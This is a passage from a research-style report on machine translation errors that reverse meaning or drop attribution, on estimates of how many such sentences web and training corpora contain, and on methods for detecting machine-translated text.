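"Happiness" has a value of 0.856 and "anger" −0.669. Half the gap between them is 0.76, so the score drops from 0.85 to 0.20. Across the 400 tweets, the correction raised BLEU's agreement with the human ratings from 0.16 to 0.33 and BERTScore's to 0.59.

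The correction requires a human reference, and it can't detect a change in who feels the emotion. One system translated "I was saddened by him" as "I made him sad". The emotion is still sadness, but the speaker now causes it instead of feeling it. None of the three scores penalised such errors, with or without the correction.

### Who did what to whom

Some verbs are prone to this kind of swap because languages arrange their subjects and objects differently. In French, the person being missed is the grammatical subject, so "Mary misses Jim" is literally "Jim is lacking to Mary". *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) gives three systems' French translations of three sentences with "miss". All nine are wrong, but only Google's translation of "Mary sorely misses Jim" is a clean reversal, meaning that Jim sorely misses Mary. Most of the others mean something closer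 to "lacks" or "is absent from".

Hebrew has a similar problem. The usual way to say that Dana likes Danny is, roughly, "Danny finds favour in Dana's eyes". *Part of Speech and Universal Dependency effects on English Arabic Machine Translation* (2021) reports that Google Translate turned this into "Danny likes Dana".

Systems can make other errors in longer sentences. In *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021), one system moved "the fathers" from the main clause into a relative clause, which changed their role in the event. All these examples come from deliberately difficult or artificial sentences. There appears to be no published estimate of how often systems swap roles in ordinary text.

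Even tests on political text can miss translations that swap who did what to whom. Osorio and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell conflict from cooperation in UN sentences, and it did about as well on machine translations as on professional ones. But "The army attacked the rebels" and "The rebels attacked the army" both count as conflict, so a translation system could swap the attacker and the target every time without affecting the result.

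Translation can also attribute a statement to the wrong person when the original omits a pronoun. *A Survey on Zero Pronoun Translation* (2023) describes how speakers of Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and other languages often leave out pronouns that are clear from context. English usually requires a subject, so the translator has to supply one. Suppose a Chinese article says that a minister met a union leader and then, with no subject, "admitted lying". If the minister is a man and the union leader a woman, translating this as "she admitted lying" attributes his confession to her.

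Recent work covers parts of this problem. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) tests whether language models can work out who a Chinese sentence refers to when it omits the pronoun, which a translator must do before choosing the right English pronoun. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) uses a language model to plant errors in English translations, then tests whether quality scores detect them. One planted error removes the speaker of a quotation by changing "The Master said" to "Said". Because the errors are planted, they don't show how often such errors occur naturally.

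### From "critics say" to fact

A translation can also remove the speaker and leave the claim. Suppose an invented news sentence, "Critics say the bridge is unsafe", is translated as the equivalent of "The bridge is unsafe". Both sentences are affirmative, and every remaining word is correct. But the original is true as long as critics said it, even if the bridge is safe, while the translation is true only if the bridge is unsafe. If the article goes on to defend the bridge, the translation also makes the article's author assert the claim they were rebutting.

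Some languages can mark a claim as second-hand with a few letters. In Turkish, "Köprü güvenli değil" means "The bridge is not safe". Changing "değil" to "değilmiş" signals that the speaker heard or inferred this. A system that ignores the "-miş" ending turns a rumour into a statement of fact, much as ignoring "-ma" turns a denial into an affirmation. Current models may be good at keeping a plain "not", as Nguyen and colleagues found, but that doesn't guarantee they will keep "-miş".

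Evidentiality is the marking of how a speaker knows something. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) contains a rare measurement of whether translation preserves it, based on 120 paragraphs first written in Russian or Spanish. Retention was 80% in two of the four comparisons and 100% in the other two. Russian and Spanish mostly express evidentiality with words such as "reportedly", so these figures are a poor guide to Turkish, which marks it with verb endings. No one appears to have measured the error rate for hearsay markers in ordinary machine-translated text.

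Words of certainty and doubt have been studied slightly more. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, compared Google's English translations of three classic Russian novels with published human ones. Google's translations used a significantly narrower range of these words, because they tended to repeat the same common translation. The human translators slightly widened the range.

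A translation can use a narrower range of hedges without using fewer of them. If a system translates both "supposedly" and "apparently" as "apparently", every sentence still has its hedge, but the scepticism of "supposedly" is gone. Machine translation also doesn't always reduce variety over time. In transcripts of Russian presidential press conferences, Google's version exaggerated a late rise in the number of different words for certainty and doubt. Comstock and colleagues counted distinct words across whole texts, so their results can't show how many individual claims became more certain.

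### Translating through a third language

When there is too little parallel text for a pair of languages, developers often translate through an intermediate one. Irish usually goes through English, for example, and Basque through Spanish. This gives errors two chances to occur. If the first step reverses a sentence with probability *p* and the second does so independently with probability *q*, the final version is reversed with probability

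*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

because two reversals cancel out. If both rates were 3%, the combined rate would be 5.8%.

Poncelas, Lohar and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Indirect Machine Translation on Sentiment Classification*, tested this route on customer feedback. They translated French, Spanish and Japanese comments into English, then into a final language, and used a separate classifier for each language to decide whether the comments were positive. The table shows the share of comments each classifier got right. Where the final language is also the original, the comments were translated into English and back.

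| Original language | Untranslated | In English | English, then French | English, then Spanish | English, then Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 78.8% | 75.4% | 77.9% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Spanish | 85.6% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 85.2% | 67.2% |
| Japanese | 81.6% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |

The second step often didn't lower accuracy further, and sometimes raised it. Accuracy can rise even if the second system didn't repair the translations, because the classifiers differ in quality and a second translation can replace slang with standard words, which makes informal comments easier to classify.

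Individual errors could persist through translation into another language and back. A satisfied Spanish customer wrote "seguro volveré", meaning "I will come back for sure". "Seguro" can also mean "insurance", so the English version was "I will return insurance". Translated back into Spanish, the comment still said that the customer would return the insurance, which reads something like a complaint.

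*Omnilingual MT* found that an unusual Russian word order could disappear in the English translation and reappear in the Spanish one. But the attribution to the bridge's critics is unlikely to reappear, because once the English version is only "The bridge is unsafe", the second system has no sign that anyone else made the claim.

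## How many reversed sentences does machine translation put on the web?

By a rough calculation, machine translation has reversed the meaning of between 10 and 7,650 of every million sentences on the web, depending mainly on the language and the age of the translation software. The range is wide because researchers have measured the inputs to this calculation separately, in different languages and on different kinds of text. The share of web text that translation software produced is one of the hardest inputs to estimate.

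### Translations in Common Crawl

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of translated web text. It started with ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from Common Crawl. The developers of ccMatrix had used a program called LASER to represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, then paired sentences in different languages whose lists were similar.

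Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into groups, working from the closest match to the loosest. If neither sentence in a pair belonged to a group yet, the pair started a new one. If only one sentence did, the other joined that group, and if both did, the researchers skipped the pair. The English–Spanish pair "hello" and "hola" and the English–Portuguese pair "hello" and "olá" became one group of three. After removing duplicates and near-duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups. They call the number of languages in a group its parallelism.

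For the 54 languages with the most text, the researchers could compare the number of these sentences with the total in the same crawls. They found at least one translation for 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones. These percentages include originals as well as translations, and human as well as machine translations, so they don't measure how much of the text is machine-translated. They also leave out any translation that LASER failed to match with its original.

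Languages with less text tend to be in larger groups. The average parallelism was 4.0 for the ten languages with the most text in ccMatrix and 8.6 for the ten with the least. To test whether machine translation had produced the larger groups, Thompson and colleagues scored samples of a million sentence pairs with CometQE, a model that rates a translation against its source without a human reference. The average score across eight translation directions was 74.5 for groups of two languages and 68.3 for groups of eight or more. The larger groups scored lower in every direction, with gaps from 3.3 points (Japanese to English) to 8.8 points (Chinese to English).

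Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation produced most of the highly parallel text. The scores are indirect evidence, because a large group can contain two sentences that LASER matched to a third but never to each other, and such loose matches would also lower the scores. But the conclusion has some independent support. The developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of parallel text, told the researchers that they had removed most of their text in smaller languages by using simple rules to detect common website translation plug-ins.

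The study also looked at what gets translated in bulk. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and they classed 22.5% of the sentences found in two languages as conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% of those found in eight or more. The researchers looked up 100 sentences from the second set online. Most came from low-effort articles, on subjects such as tips for new boat owners, that someone had apparently written in English to earn advertising money. Reversing a sentence about deciding to be happy probably does little harm, but health, beauty and fitness made up about the same share of both sets (6.5% and 6.4%), and a lost "not" on those subjects could be dangerous.

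### What the 57% figure means

Some news coverage greatly overstated these results. According to VICE's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*, more than half of all sentences on the web have been translated into two or more languages. The figure behind this is 57.1%, which is the sum of the last three rows here:

| Languages in the group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences |
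|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% |

The table includes only sentences that have at least one translation. It leaves out more than 90% of the English sentences in the crawls, because the researchers could find no translation of them. It therefore shows only that when a web sentence has a translation, it usually has translations in at least two other languages.

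The researchers claim that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages (those with little text online). This is plausible, but they couldn't calculate the translated share for the 36 smallest languages in the study because they lacked totals for those languages. They also don't expect the pattern to extend to languages that translation software doesn't support.

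### Newer measurements

The crawls in ccMatrix date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chatbots made fluent translation widely available. Thompson and colleagues knew of no newer public collection suitable for the same analysis. More recent studies cover single languages or small samples, and most of them count translated text together with other kinds of bad text.

The clearest figure is for Yiddish. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used training collection first described in 2021. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site, ran a second language-identification program, and checked hundreds of sites by hand. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine translated, another 21.9% were in Hebrew, and only 42.2% were genuine Yiddish from sources the researchers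 had validated. Although the study is new, the web pages are about as old as those in ccMatrix.

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a training collection that includes crawls up to 2025. Speakers of 23 languages read samples and marked documents that seemed unnatural, including very obvious machine translation, keyword lists and boilerplate. The estimated share of unnatural documents was 24–30% for Czech, 10–21% for French and at most 1% for Catalan. These figures depend heavily on the annotator. One Czech annotator marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and another marked 1%.

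There is better evidence that automatic text of some kind has increased. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) compares text collected from the websites of South Slavic countries in 2021–22 and again in 2024, by nearly the same method. The researchers inspected the sites that contributed the most text to each crawl and rejected those with machine translation, automatically generated text or severe encoding problems. In Slovenian, Croatian and closely related languages, the rejected sites had supplied 1% of texts in 2021–22 and 15% in 2024. The researchers didn't report separate figures for each problem, but they suspect that text-generation tools caused most of the increase.

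A study of Slovak web text suggests that these categories are hard to separate. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had a language model search the Slovak part of FineWeb2 for systematic defects. The model described one set of sites, with 0.28% of the documents, or about 74,000, as machine translated. But a native speaker who read 14 of these documents, without knowing where they came from, found only one defective, about the same rate as in a random sample. The speaker judged whether each text was in Slovak and useful, not whether it matched an original, so a fluent page with a reversed warning could easily have passed.

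### Wikipedia

Errors in Wikipedia could have more influence than errors on an ordinary website, because developers often include its articles several times in a model's training data. Wikipedia can also supply much of the text in smaller languages. In seven of HPLT 3.0's language collections, at least a quarter of the documents are Wikipedia pages.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that the Cebuano and Swedish editions of Wikipedia include millions of pages made by automatic methods. These pages aren't necessarily translations, since a program can also fill a template with facts from a database. The same study found an Italian contributor with 57 articles that one detector flagged as AI-generated. The contributor had openly described them as translations from French Wikipedia.

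Organised translation with language models has caused more obvious problems. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate articles with tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT. The association advertised more than 1,500 published articles. An editor who checked several translations found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the election. Editors decided to block any of the association's translators who received four warnings about unverifiable content within six months and then repeated the error. The association has since added a check in which a second language model compares the translation with the original.

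None of the errors in that report is a reversed sentence, but editors checking sources might miss one, because a citation can lead to the right page even when the article has lost a "not". English Wikipedia has prohibited articles written by language models since March 2026, but it still allows machine translation from other editions.

### Text translated for training

Developers also create translated text, and in some languages there is now far more of it than people have written online. Idahl and colleagues' collection contains about 4.8 trillion tokens translated from the same 155 million English documents. It has 153 times as much Irish and 182 times as much Maltese as HPLT 3.0, which consists of ordinary web text, but HPLT 3.0 has five to six times as much German and Spanish.

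For Irish and Maltese, Idahl and colleagues used small translation systems that process one sentence at a time. They chose among several candidate systems by asking one native speaker of each of seven languages to rate translations of ten documents. The speakers mainly rated fluency but also penalised missing or invented text. Neither Irish nor Maltese was among the seven languages, and ten documents are far too few to measure how often a system reverses a sentence.

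In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated educational web pages from English into nine languages, including Swahili and Welsh, to produce a collection of 1.7 trillion tokens. They deliberately chose a weak system, a small model that translated sentence by sentence, to learn how poor a translation could be and still be useful for training.

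Other projects translate speech or translate into English. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) includes English and Spanish YouTube transcripts translated into Dutch, and Idahl and colleagues mention FineTranslations, a collection of text translated into English from more than 500 languages. Hossain and colleagues found that conversation contains a lot of negation, so a system translating transcripts has more opportunities to drop a negation.

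Translation quality can vary greatly between languages within a single project. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports that an early check for characters from the wrong script flagged 41% of translated documents in Odia but 0.4% in Hindi. Some flagged text was probably correct, such as an English name left in English letters. Still, a low error rate in Hindi would be poor evidence of a low rate in Odia.

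### A worked estimate

The share of web sentences that machine translation has reversed is the product of four quantities:

reversed share = *n* × *e* × *m* × *r*

Here *n* is the share of sentences that contain a negation, *e* is the share of those that the system translates with a negation error, *m* is the share of web text that is machine translated, and *r* is the share of those errors that reverse the meaning.

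The values of *n* and *e* for older systems come from the ranges that Hossain and colleagues reported. The high value of *m*, 30%, is the Yiddish figure. The low value, 5%, is a guess for a large language, on the assumption that many of the sentences with a translation are originals or human translations. The values of *r* are also guesses, because nobody has measured how many negation errors are full reversals. For newer systems, the table uses an error rate of 1%, slightly above what Nguyen and colleagues found for simple negated Chinese sentences.

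| | Older systems, low | Older systems, high | Newer systems, low | Newer systems, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a negation (*n*) | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Negation errors in those (*e*) | 3% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Machine-translated text (*m*) | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Negation errors per million sentences | 150 | 15,300 | 50 | 900 |
| Errors that reverse the meaning (*r*) | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
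| Reversed sentences per million | 30 | 7,650 | 10 | 450 |

The Slovak part of FineWeb2 has about 11.6 billion words, or about 770 million sentences at an average of 15 words each. Even at 30 reversals per million sentences, it would contain about 23,000 reversed sentences. At 7,650 per million, it would contain nearly six million. The second estimate is almost certainly too high for Slovak, because its inputs come from Turkish, Yiddish and English conversation.

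Newer systems cut the high estimate by a factor of 17, but the web won't improve that quickly. If old and new software each produced half of the machine-translated text, the average error rate in the high case would be 9%, and the web would still have about 4,050 reversed sentences per million, nearly all from the old software. Cheaper translation could also increase *m* and offset some of the improvement.

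When developers deliberately machine-translate a whole collection, *m* is 100%. Tang and colleagues found that their systems mistranslated about 4% of negations from English to German and 7% from English to Chinese. If a fifth of the sentences contain a negation, 5% of negations are mistranslated and half of those errors reverse the meaning, the collection would contain 5,000 reversed sentences per million. A newer system with a 1% error rate would reduce this to 1,000.

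The estimate could be wrong for several reasons:

- Hossain and colleagues measured translation into English, whereas most bulk translation on the web seems to go from English into other languages. Their systems were also the best competition entries, and a free plug-in may be worse.
- The high case combines the worst value for every input. It's unlikely that any one language has all of them.
- Text that people translate in bulk is unusual. It contains more opinion, which should mean more negation, but its sentences are short. English sentences averaged 60 characters in groups of eight or more languages and 104 in groups of two. Short sentences have less room for a negation and are probably easier to translate.
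- The Yiddish figure is a share of documents, not sentences, and it includes only the translations that the researchers could recognise.
- Some site owners correct the translations before publishing them, which the calculation ignores.
- The calculation covers only negation. Praise that became a complaint, swapped subjects and objects, and lost attributions would all add to the total.

### Why ordinary audits miss reversals

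A direct count would avoid most of these problems, but the usual audits of web text aren't designed to provide one. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), a study of text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, describes the best-known audit. In 2022, Kreutzer and colleagues sorted 100 random examples from each of 205 language collections into a few simple categories that even people who didn't speak the language could use. In one collection of English–Lombard sentence pairs, only 12% were usable translations.

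An audit like this can find text in the wrong language or pairs that don't match at all, but 100 examples are too few to count reversals. Even if software had translated every sentence in the sample, the expected number of reversals, using the inputs for older systems, would be only 0.06 in the low case and about 2.6 in the high case. It would be lower on ordinary web pages, where most text isn't translated. At a rate of 450 per million, a researcher would have to check about 22,000 sentences to find ten reversals, and would need the original of every translated sentence.

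### Repeated errors

An average rate doesn't show whether the errors are spread across many subjects or concentrated on a few, which probably affects what a model learns more than the total does. Suppose 1,000 English health pages say honey is not safe for babies, and a system reverses 5% of such warnings when it translates them into Turkish. If the errors are random, about 50 Turkish pages will say honey is safe for babies and 950 will say it isn't. Training data that included all of these pages would contain the correct version 19 times as often as the false one.

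Now suppose that all 1,000 pages use the same sentence and that the system always translates it the same way. It will get either every page right or every page wrong. If it reverses one such sentence in 20, the overall error rate is still 5%, but for one subject in 20 the model will see only wrong pages from this system, with no correct ones to outnumber them.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Wang and colleagues' system translated each sentence without its context and always chose the most probable next word, so an identical sentence should get an identical translation wherever it appears. An error can also recur with a particular word, as when Google Translate almost always gave "rahiba" its negative sense in Arabic reviews. But a small change in wording can change the translation, and a language model that uses the whole page as context may translate the same sentence differently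 on different pages. Websites that use different software are also less likely to share an error.

A single operator can publish enough text to make repeated errors a serious problem. Šuppa and colleagues found that the largest defect in the Slovak part of FineWeb2 was a content farm, a network of machine-generated pages on 2,851 web addresses. It accounted for 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and its share of documents peaked at 38.7% in a single crawl in early 2023. The researchers don't describe these pages as translated, but if the operator of a similar network used one translation system for everything, the system's recurring errors would appear on thousands of sites that look independent.

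The existing figures don't measure how often reversed sentences appear on the web, because Thompson and colleagues kept only one copy of each sentence. A mistranslation that appears on 10,000 pages counts the same in their data as one that appears on a single page.

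## Can machine-translated pages be recognised?

Software can usually tell a translation from an original if it has about 2,000 words of a familiar kind of text. Telling a machine translation from a human one is harder. On single sentences, recent detectors are right between 50% and 80% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They do worse on subjects and translation systems missing from their training data. For web pages, the URL is sometimes a better clue than the text.

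### What gives a translation away

Even a correct translation usually shows some translationese. Translators tend to repeat common words, spell out what the original left implicit and follow the norms of the target language more rigidly than native writers do. They also carry over some of the source's word order and grammar, which linguists call interference.

These traces are mostly differences in how often certain words appear, so a single sentence shows few of them. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found that in German, frequent use of "auch" ("also") was one of the strongest signs of an original text, while "äußerst" ("extremely") suggested a translation. Katz and colleagues found that words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 10.2% of the content words on known Yiddish sites but only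 3.6% on suspected machine translations. Subject matter probably explains part of that gap, since many of the suspected translations came from gambling and gaming sites, where religious vocabulary is rarely needed.

### Counting words and grammar

The traditional detector is a classifier that works from such frequencies. A researcher collects originals and translations, runs a program that labels each word's part of speech, and converts every passage into a list of counts. The classifier, often a type called a support vector machine (SVM), then learns how much weight to give each count. Valentini and colleagues list the accuracies that Volansky, Ordan and Wintner reported in 2015 for English, using one type of feature at a time:

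| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 65% |
| Average word length | 66% |
| Number of different words, as a share of all words | 72% |
| Individual pronouns | 77% |
| Punctuation | 81% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | 96% |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 98% |
| Three-word patterns with at least two function words | 100% |

Valentini and colleagues trained an SVM for each of five languages on a combination of similar features. For German, Spanish, Greek and English, they used passages of about 2,000 tokens from the European Parliament, and the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time. For Pashto, they had only 800 short training passages, from Wikipedia, and accuracy was 87.5%. Humans produced all the training translations, but the English classifier still labelled 90% of Google's translations as translated, so human and machine translations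 must share many traces.

The near-perfect scores partly reflect easy conditions. The researchers repeated the test on a stricter version of the parliamentary data that includes only speeches by confirmed native speakers. Accuracy fell to 96.7% for German, 94.2% for English and 88.5% for Spanish. The German classifier recognised every translation by the language model Llama in the first test but only 60.6% in the second. It had fewer than half as many training passages the second time, which may explain some of the drop.

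Shorter passages are also harder to classify. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) classified single paragraphs from novels, replacing every word with its part of speech so that the classifier couldn't rely on subject matter. It was right 76% of the time on books it was not trained on.

### Neural classifiers

A neural classifier learns its own features from the text. *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* (2021) describes an early one that reached 81.0% on European Parliament data. Later ones started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and *Explaining Translationese* (2022) reports that they substantially outperformed SVMs with hand-made features. But if most of the translations in the training data are about one subject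 and most of the originals are about another, a neural classifier can score well by recognising the subject instead of signs of translation.

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, avoided this problem by comparing human and machine translations of the same sentences. They trained two neural classifiers, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on 110,000 sentences of European Union law in English or Spanish, translated by professionals or by four open models. They then tested the classifiers on legal, medical and conversational text. The test translations came from the same four models and from three commercial ones not used in training: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Afrikaans and Swahili, they trained on only 3,000 sentences of general text and tested only with the four open models. None of the classifiers were given the source text.

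The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of human translations and the share of machine translations that a classifier labels correctly. A passage is a few consecutive sentences totalling at most 300 tokens.

| Test text | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, passages | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU law | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| English, medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
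| English, conversation | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish, EU law | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Spanish, medical | 67% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Afrikaans, general | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
| Afrikaans, conversation | 67% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| Swahili, general | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |
| Swahili, conversation | 59% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

Classifiers trained on legal text did little better than guessing on single English sentences about medicine. Longer passages helped in every case but one. Translations from unfamiliar systems were harder to recognise. mDeBERTa recognised 76% of the legal sentences translated by the four familiar models but 67% of those translated by the commercial ones. The high Afrikaans scores would probably also fall on translations from unfamiliar systems.

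A classifier with high balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. On English medical passages, XLM-R caught about 96% of the machine translations, but its balanced accuracy was 86%, which means it also flagged about 24% of the human translations. If a developer used it to filter 1,000 web passages, 50 of them machine translated, and its error rates stayed the same, it would remove 48 of the machine translations and 228 other passages. The false-alarm rate on real web pages could be quite different, because most of them aren't translations and the researchers didn't test the classifier on untranslated text.

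Yemanberhan and colleagues also asked the three commercial models to identify machine translations. In English legal text, Claude flagged 23% of the machine translations and 26% of the human ones, so its answers did not help tell the two apart. GPT-5 and Gemini did no better. The models seem to call most text human, whoever translated it, though the researchers describe them as good at recognising human translations. The models did better in Spanish legal text, flagging 57–60% of machine translations and 12–16% of human ones, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers added six labelled examples to the prompt.

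Detectors built for AI-written text do not reliably recognise machine translations. *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model* (García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez, 2026) reports that a system that had won a contest for detecting AI-written text scored between 49% and 57% on translations. Such detectors also disagree. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, one detector flagged 57 translated articles, and another flagged none of them.

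### Using the source text

García-Romero and colleagues' own detector feeds both the source sentence and its translation into NLLB, an open translation model, and records the model's internal numbers at a middle layer as it processes the translation. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether a human or a machine wrote the translation. This can work because machine translations are usually more predictable to another translation system than human translations are.

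The detector's accuracy on single news sentences ranged from 60% to 80%, depending on the languages and the translation system. Between German and Spanish, it beat the best earlier method by 8 to 14 percentage points. It was less reliable on output from an unfamiliar system. For example, a version trained to recognise German-to-Spanish translations by MADLAD was right 80% of the time on MADLAD's output but only 64% on another system's. The detector also needs the original text, which a pretraining collection rarely keeps beside the translation, and this is the larger obstacle for most uses on web text.

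### Translating there and back

Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, translated a text into another language and back, then measured how similar the result was to the original. Machine-translated text should change less, because the system tends to choose the same wording again. The method was right 75.0% of the time on sentences translated from French.

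This method doesn't need the original text, but it needs a system that translates the language well, and researchers have mostly tested such methods on major languages. It also takes a lot of computation, since a developer would have to translate every document in the collection twice.

### Comparing two language models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, measure how strongly a text reads like a translation instead of sorting texts into two groups. They had large language models translate English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. They then trained one small model on the literal versions and another on the idiomatic ones. For a source text *x* and a translation *y*, the index is

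T-index(*y* | *x*) = log *P*literal(*y* | *x*) − log *P*idiomatic(*y* | *x*)

where each *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the translation. If the two logarithms are −40 and −46, the index is 6, which means that the literal model finds the translation about 400 times as probable as the idiomatic model does. A rare name or an unusual subject lowers both probabilities by a similar amount, so subtracting one logarithm from the other largely cancels its effect.

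Liu and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 passages from *Oliver Twist*. The index separated new literal translations from idiomatic ones with 95.8% accuracy, and it stayed above 90% on other novels, journalism and web text, including translations by a different model. An ordinary neural classifier did almost as well on *Oliver Twist* but fell to 56.8% on German translations, where the index reached 79.0%. The researchers chose the best cutoff for each test afterwards, so the index's scores are somewhat inflated.

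Ordinary translations differ less than these deliberate extremes. When five human judges agreed on which of two Chinese translations read more like a translation, the index matched their choice 84.6% of the time, but when they split three to two, it matched the majority only 57.8% of the time. The index is therefore a good way to choose the more natural of two translations, but it wasn't built to decide whether a web page is a translation, and it too needs the source text.

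### Clues from the page

A site that publishes the same pages in dozens of languages probably uses translation software. Katz and colleagues suspected some sites because of their web addresses, and checked them by counting how many language versions of each site Common Crawl had recorded. In samples of 50 sites, the suspected sites had an average of 25 versions marked with a language code, while known Yiddish sites had fewer than one. Thompson and colleagues used a related signal, the number of languages in which a sentence appeared.

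Site-wide clues don't depend on the length or fluency of the text, but they can mislead. Government portals may publish genuine translations in many languages, while a site with a single machine-translated version looks like any bilingual site. Katz and colleagues couldn't calculate an accuracy for their method, because nobody knows for certain which pages are translations. Some developers also look for traces of website translation plug-ins, but traces in a page's code are lost once the text has been extracted.

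Unlike ordinary websites, Wikipedia publishes a record of who edited each article, which is unusually useful for recognising machine translation. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) describes classifiers for the Egyptian Arabic edition, where someone had mass-produced articles by translating templates. An SVM that used only the number of editors separated these articles from human-written ones with 100% accuracy.

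Without one, a suspicion can be impossible to check. In Šuppa and colleagues' study, language-identification programs disagreed about only 12 of the roughly 74,000 documents on the suspected Slovak translation sites, so neither the programs nor the native speaker's reading helped. Either the web addresses were misleading or the translations read well.

### Models that write as if they were translating

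Language models can leave the same traces as translation when they write directly in a language. Valentini and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 the first sentence of a parliamentary speech and asked them to continue it. The SVM labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. On the stricter data, the classifier flagged little or none of the models' English, and the German figures were 18 to 26 percentage points higher than the English ones.

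Human readers may not recognise machine-translated text. A native German speaker judged individual sentences from the experiment and marked none of Gemini's as translated, although the sample was small. The models rarely used odd-sounding words, but they used common words such as "auch" about as often as translators do.

The models may process text internally in a form close to English, even when they write in German, or they may imitate translated text in their training data. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers suggest testing models whose training data is documented. They also found fewer traces in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, and suggest that this might be because the models saw less translated text in Greek and Pashto. That may be true of the total amount, but the evidence from Common Crawl suggests that translations make up a larger share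 of the text in small languages.

A filter could mistake an article that a model wrote directly in German for a translation and reject it.

### Better translators leave fewer traces

Yemanberhan and colleagues used an automatic quality score to sort the machine translations into three groups. When given labelled examples, the commercial models flagged about 46% of the worst translations and 16% of the best. On passages, mDeBERTa's rate fell from 88% for the worst translations to 55% for the best. XLM-R, however, flagged 80% to 83% of passages in every group, so good translations seem to retain some traces of machine translation. Both classifiers' rates were also fairly steady on single sentences, but this is weaker evidence because, on English medical sentences, they also flagged about two thirds of the human translations.

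A translation can also look natural and be less accurate. Griebel and Underwood measured how closely translated paragraphs resembled original English and compared this with an automatic score for faithfulness to the source. After they allowed for paragraph length, the correlation was −0.08, so paragraphs that looked more like original English tended to be very slightly less faithful. The automatic score may favour literal translations, but the result gives no reason to think that the translations a detector misses are the correct ones.

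A filter would still remove some sentences whose meaning had been reversed. It catches clumsy translations most easily, and many of those probably come from older systems, which made more negation errors. It would leave behind the fluent translations, in which readers are least likely to suspect a mistake.

### What a filter would throw away

Removing machine-translated pages discards little of the text available in English but a large share of it in some smaller languages. After Katz and colleagues set aside the Hebrew pages in the Yiddish part of mC4, suspected machine translations made up 38% of what remained. They could do without these pages because they had more than 12,000 scanned Yiddish books, with about 720 million words, to use instead. The model they trained on the new collection outperformed open models of similar size on their Yiddish tests, but it had also received extra training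 in Yiddish, so the result doesn't show how much removing the translations helped.

Few small languages have a library like that. A developer who combined Idahl and colleagues' translated Maltese text with the ordinary web text in HPLT 3.0, and then removed all translations, would lose more than 99% of the collection. The lost text could have been useful. Idahl and colleagues cite studies of Basque and Indian languages in which models trained on machine-translated text were competitive on standard tests with models trained on native text.

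*MT Detection in Web-Scraped Parallel Corpora* (2011) describes a filter that removes machine-translated text from web data. In some cases, translation systems trained on the filtered data outperformed those trained on the unfiltered collection.

### A reversed sentence looks like any other

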